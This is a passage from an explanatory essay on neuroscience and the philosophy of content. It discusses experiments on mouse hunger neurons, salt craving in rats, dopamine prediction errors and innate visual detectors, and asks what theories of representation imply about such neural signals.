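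Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, recorded these neurons in freely moving mice. They gave the neurons a gene for a protein that glows more brightly when a cell is active, and measured their combined glow through an optical fibre placed just above them. After a night without food, each mouse received a pellet of chow. Activity began to fall as soon as the pellet appeared and was 37% lower five minutes later. On average, 96% of the fall came before the first bite.

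The size of the change depended on what the hungry mice encountered:

| What the mouse encountered | Change in activity |
|---|---|
| A rubber stopper the size of a pellet | +5% after 5 minutes |
| Chow | −37% after 5 minutes |
| Peanut butter | −54% after 5 minutes |
| Peanut butter it could see and smell but not reach | −39% after 2 minutes |
| Hidden peanut butter it could only smell | −12% after 1 minute, and no lasting change |

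In mice that weren't hungry, chow hardly changed neural activity, but peanut butter still lowered it by 24%. In hungry mice, chow lowered activity within seconds. When the experimenters took the chow away after two minutes, activity took minutes to recover.

The neurons responded to chow the first time the experimenters presented it, but laboratory mice normally grow up eating chow, so the response could have been learned. Chocolate is a better test, since these mice had never encountered it. The neurons also responded to chocolate the first time, but the response took about 40 seconds to develop, compared with 17 seconds by the fourth time. Chen and colleagues conclude that the mice could recognise chocolate as food without experience, and that learning then made the response faster.

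Nicholas Betley's team found clearer evidence of learning. In their experiments, cues that predicted food came to quieten the same neurons (*Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, 2015).

### Two strawberry gels

Food normally looks, smells and tastes like something as well as providing energy. Su, Alhadeff and Betley (2017), in *Nutritive, Post-ingestive Signals Are the Primary Regulators of AgRP Neuron Activity*, separated these properties. Neuroscience News' *Shutting Off Hunger's Alarm System* describes how they used two strawberry gels with the same flavour, only one of which contained calories:

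1. Hungry mice saw and smelled the calorie-free gel for the first time. Their hunger neurons did not respond.
2. The mice ate the gel. Activity fell, but only for about 200 seconds, and the fall became smaller when they ate the gel again on later occasions.
3. The same mice ate the gel that contained calories. Activity fell and stayed low.
4. The next time they received this gel, activity fell before they ate any.

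Other mice started with the gel that contained calories. When they later received the calorie-free gel, activity again fell in advance, but it recovered after about 200 seconds. Putting nutrients directly into the stomachs of mice also produced lasting falls in activity, without any sight or taste of food, and more calories produced larger falls.

It isn't clear why unfamiliar chocolate quietened the neurons immediately when unfamiliar strawberry gel didn't. Innate circuits might respond to the smell of chocolate as a sign of food. Chen's mice had also encountered peanut butter before the experiments, and chocolate may have smelled similar enough for the response to carry over.

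The gel experiments show what keeps the response accurate. The flavour quietens the neurons first, and signals from the gut then maintain or end the effect. The mouse also learns from the result, so the same flavour has a different effect next time. This resembles Byrnes's short-term predictor, with the flavour as context and the gut as supervisor. But the mice learned from a single meal. At the learning rate of 0.2 in the spider example, one meal would produce only a fifth of the full response, so if the brain uses such a predictor here, it must learn much faster.

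The hunger neurons may also contribute to the learning. *AgRP Neuron Activity Promotes Associations Between Sensory and Nutritive Signals* (Nyema, McKnight and colleagues, 2023) reports that activity in these neurons strengthens the association between a flavour and the nutrients that follow it, although the effect depends on the animal's sex.

### Food, energy or expected energy?

High activity in these neurons might be about a lack of food nearby, a lack of energy in the body, or a shortage that has not happened yet.

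Walker, Lowenstein and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance*, provide evidence for the last of these. They recorded hunger neurons continuously for almost a day. When they removed the food at nightfall, the neurons' activity rose sharply within an hour. At that point, levels of ghrelin, insulin and leptin, three hormones that reflect the body's energy supply, had not changed significantly.

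| Observation | No food nearby | Body short of energy now | Shortage to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity falls when a hungry mouse sees chow, before it eats | Fits | Doesn't fit | Fits |
| Activity falls when nutrients enter the stomach directly | Doesn't fit | Fits | Fits |
| Activity rises when food disappears, before the hormones change | Fits | Doesn't fit | Fits |

Expected calories affect AgRP neurons even before the mouse eats. *Ghrelin signalling in AgRP neurons links metabolic state to the sensory regulation* notes that the fall in their activity is larger when the animal needs more energy, and when the food or its cue predicts more calories. The response to the calorie-free gel also fits this interpretation, as a false prediction that the gut corrects 200 seconds later.

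The activity could also be a command, as Klein and Martínez think hunger is. If it means "look for food", it should stop when the mouse finds food or when nutrients reach its stomach, and start when food disappears. That fits all three observations too. Chen and colleagues suggest that the early fall evolved to stop mice foraging once they had found something to eat. The command reading is better than the view that the activity is about the body's present shortage and that the sight of chow causes an error. On that view, the activity would be wrong before almost every meal, and the errors would be useful.

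The neurons that make mice eat become less active before a meal begins. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* offers an explanation for how they still affect eating. Switching them on before food is available makes mice eat more when it arrives, because the effect outlasts the activity. The experiments also suggested that the activity can be rewarding, whereas Betley's team had found that mice avoid it and will even run across a room to turn off the light that activates these neurons. Perhaps the activity is unpleasant when there is nothing to eat but makes food more rewarding when there is. If so, it does not correspond simply to pleasure or displeasure, which makes it harder to apply Carruthers's theory to hunger.

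Walker and colleagues also found one route by which information about food reaches the hunger neurons. Another group of cells in the hypothalamus, identified by the gene *Sim2*, excites them. These *Sim2* cells quieten within seconds when a hungry mouse receives chow, but not when a thirsty mouse receives water. Mice eat less if experimenters silence the *Sim2* cells for a long time.

This arrangement is compatible with Turner's argument, because the *Sim2* cells develop in a predictable place and learning can then change what activates them. The recordings do not show where in the brain the learning happens.

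### A sudden taste for salt

The mice needed at least one meal to learn about a new gel. In another experiment, a change in an animal's body reversed its response to a learned cue before it had any chance to learn anything new.

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid out of the wall. One lever always came before a squirt of water, about three times as salty as the sea, through a tube into the rat's mouth. Another lever on the opposite wall came before sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

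After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers injected the rats, which had never been short of salt, with drugs that cause a craving for it. The next day the levers appeared again, but no liquid followed. The rats approached the salt lever the first time they saw it, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Most also licked their lips or paws, as rats do when they taste something good. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change.

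The researchers did not give the rats salty water until later that day. The rats now responded as if they liked it, and overnight they drank about 21 ml of a weaker salt solution, compared with about 3 ml normally. Several days later, when their salt levels had recovered, the salt lever attracted them much less.

The simple model of reward learning can't explain the rat's first approach to the lever. Suppose the unpleasant water counts as a reward of −1 and the learning rate is 0.2. After 50 pairings, the rat's estimate for the lever is almost exactly −1. Even if salt is now worth +1, the estimate doesn't change until the rat tastes some. It would then rise to −0.6, −0.28, −0.02 and 0.18 with successive tastes. Under this model, the rat should need four tastes before the lever became attractive, but it approached the lever before the first one.

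Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, conclude that the rats had learned more than how good or bad the lever was. They must also have remembered that it came before a salty taste, which the new state of their bodies made desirable. A *model-free* learner keeps only a running estimate of how good or bad things have been. A *model-based* learner also remembers what follows what, so it can work out a new value when circumstances change.

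Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula from earlier work. Leaving out any later rewards, the attraction of a cue is

attraction = *r* + log κ,

where *r* is the value the animal has learned and κ represents the present state of its brain and body. In the normal state κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the learned value stays the same. If *r* is −2 and salt depletion raises κ to 150, log κ is about 5 and the attraction becomes 3.

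This formula describes the reversal but is incomplete. If the same κ applied to every cue, the lever that predicted nothing would also have become attractive, rising from 0 to 5, but it did not. The increase must apply only to cues for salt, so the brain has to track which cues those are. Robinson and Berridge accept that the process needs a sensory memory of saltiness.

The experiment shows how an innate drive can act through learned knowledge. Genes can specify a circuit that makes a salty taste attractive when the body lacks salt. The rat then only has to learn that the lever goes with the taste. The drive doesn't need a connection to the lever, and there is no reason to think it is about levers. But the experiment can't show whether the drive is about salt or a salty taste, because every squirt contained salt and tasted salty.

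The result also limits what a mechanism like Byrnes's could store. If a predictor had connected the lever only to disgust, depletion would not have made the lever attractive. The model works better if one predictor learns to expect a salty taste, and innate circuits then produce attraction or disgust depending on the body's state.

In earlier experiments, salt-depleted rats did not favour actions that had previously produced salt until they had tasted salt while depleted. Robinson and Berridge think their own rats didn't need to taste it first because the lever was a distinctive cue that could itself become attractive. They also acknowledge that nibbling the sugar lever may have made the rats readier to approach another lever.

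### Dopamine and the wrong flavour

Robinson and Berridge examined the brains of other rats for a protein that neurons make after being active. In the part of the midbrain with many dopamine neurons, levels of this protein were more than four times higher in rats that had both been depleted of salt and seen the salt lever. Salt depletion alone had no significant effect there.

Dopamine neurons are the best-known example of innate cells that come to respond to learned cues. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded them in monkeys that received drops of juice. At first the neurons fired in a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. After the monkeys learned that a light or sound came before the juice, the neurons fired in a burst at the cue instead of at the juice. If the juice failed to arrive, they fired less than usual when it was due.

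To explain why the response moves, we need a version of the reward prediction error that takes account of time:

δ = *r* + *V*(after) − *V*(before).

Here *V* is the amount of future reward the animal expects, evaluated just before and just after each event. Suppose a cue appears at unpredictable times and is always followed by 6 drops of juice.

| Event | *r* | *V* before | *V* after | Error δ |
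|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives before the monkey has learned about the cue | 6 | 0 | 0 | +6 |
| The cue appears after learning | 0 | 0 | 6 | +6 |
| The expected juice arrives | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| The expected juice fails to arrive | 0 | 6 | 0 | −6 |

Any cue that raises the monkey's expectations will produce the burst, and the same light won't if it predicts nothing, so the neurons have not become detectors of lights. This supports Shea's view that the signal is about an error in the animal's expectation, though so far only its expectation of the *amount* of reward.

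*Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* (Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues, 2019) found that dopamine activity also contains information about what the animal failed to predict. Rats collected drops of grape or tropical punch Kool-Aid, which they liked equally. The experimenters sometimes switched the flavour without changing the number of drops, so the value of the reward stayed the same.

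The researchers recorded 30 probable dopamine neurons in seven rats. On average, the neurons fired more after a switch. The pattern of firing across all 30 differed between an unexpected grape drop and an unexpected punch drop, although neither single neurons nor the average distinguished the two. A computer program that had learned the patterns from some trials could identify the flavour in others, but only for the drops that had changed, and only in the early trials after a switch, before the rats had come to expect the new flavour. The activity was therefore related to an error in predicting the flavour rather than to the flavour itself.

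Brain scans of people gave a similar result. A picture that had predicted a sweet food smell was followed instead by an equally pleasant savoury smell, or the reverse. Activity in the midbrain showed which smell had arrived unexpectedly, but only on the first trial after the change.

If the brain uses these patterns, an innate error signal can be about a specific learned expectation, such as the expectation of grape. But a computer program's success doesn't show that the brain uses them. Each dopamine neuron branches over a large area, and some of the dopamine spreads beyond the contacts between cells, so the receiving cells may get a mixture that no longer carries the pattern. Different neurons may also receive different inputs, which would produce a pattern even if it had no function. On theories that depend on a consumer, the pattern represents the flavour only if something in the brain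 responds to it and changes the right expectation.

### Shadows and faces

The superior colliculus, the mostly innate visual area in the midbrain, resembles the spider detector more than hunger or dopamine neurons do. In 2013, Melis Yilmaz and Markus Meister showed mice a dark disc that expanded overhead, like the shadow of a diving bird. The mice ran to a shelter or froze. Other researchers have since found neurons in the superior colliculus that respond to such discs, and have made mice flee by switching on neurons there.

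Mice can learn to ignore the disc if it turns out to be harmless. Sara Mederos, Sonja Hofer and colleagues (2025) found that certain visual areas of the cortex had to be active while the mice learned this, but were no longer needed afterwards. The lasting change was in an escape-inhibiting region below the cortex. So learning can stop an innate reaction by strengthening its inhibition, and a change in behaviour doesn't necessarily mean that the detector's own content has changed.

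The superior colliculus also responds to faces. Gongchen Yu, Richard Krauzlis and colleagues (2024) recorded neurons there in monkeys and found a stronger response to faces than to other objects within 40 milliseconds, before the face areas of the cortex respond. This response resembles Conspec, the innate face detector that Johnson and Morton proposed, but it almost disappeared when the researchers blocked the main relay from the eyes to the cortex. In these monkeys, it therefore depended on signals that had passed through the early visual cortex. The monkeys had also seen faces all their lives, so its speed is not evidence that it was inborn.

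Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues (2017) tested the role of experience by raising monkeys without letting them see any faces. Their caretakers wore welding masks. Brain scans later showed that these monkeys had not developed the patches of cortex that normally respond to faces, although they had patches for other categories, such as hands. They also lacked ordinary monkeys' tendency to look at faces more than at other things.

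The absence of face patches is strong evidence that an animal must see faces for its cortex to develop the patches. It is weaker evidence against an innate preference for faces, because such a preference might fade without use. Yoichi Sugita reported in 2008 that monkeys raised without seeing faces preferred faces when they first saw them, so the results conflict.

Arcaro and colleagues also explain why face patches normally form in similar places in different monkeys. The visual cortex has a map of the visual field from birth, and monkeys tend to look straight at faces, so faces repeatedly activate the same parts of the map. The location may therefore be fairly predictable in an animal with normal experience, even though genes do not put a face detector there. If genes connected a circuit to that location, the circuit could respond to faces, but in a monkey that had never seen a face, it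 would respond to something else or to nothing.

### From activity to content

Recordings can rule out some claims about what a signal represents. They show, for example, that hunger neurons don't simply track hormones in the blood, and that dopamine neurons' response to juice depends on what the animal expects. Experimenters can also switch cells on or off to find out what the cells cause, which matters to any theory that assigns a signal's content by looking at the system that uses the signal.

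But the same recording can fit different contents, as the toad's turns towards a paper stripe did. When a mouse that has learned to expect calories from strawberry gel receives a calorie-free version, its hunger neurons quieten for 200 seconds. This change is wrong if it means "energy is coming", but correct if it means "this is the flavour from last time". On the second reading, the later recovery is a response to new information from the gut rather than the correction of an error.

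Choosing between these interpretations requires a theory of content. Papineau would ask what the consumer of the signal is for. If its job is to start and stop the search for food, quiet neurons mean roughly that the mouse has no need to search, which was false because the gel could not feed it. Neander would ask which property selection favoured the sensory system for responding to, and might choose the flavour, since calories that the mouse has not yet eaten can't affect its senses of taste or smell. Experiments can show whether the search stops and which property of the gel triggers the response, but not which of these facts determines the content.
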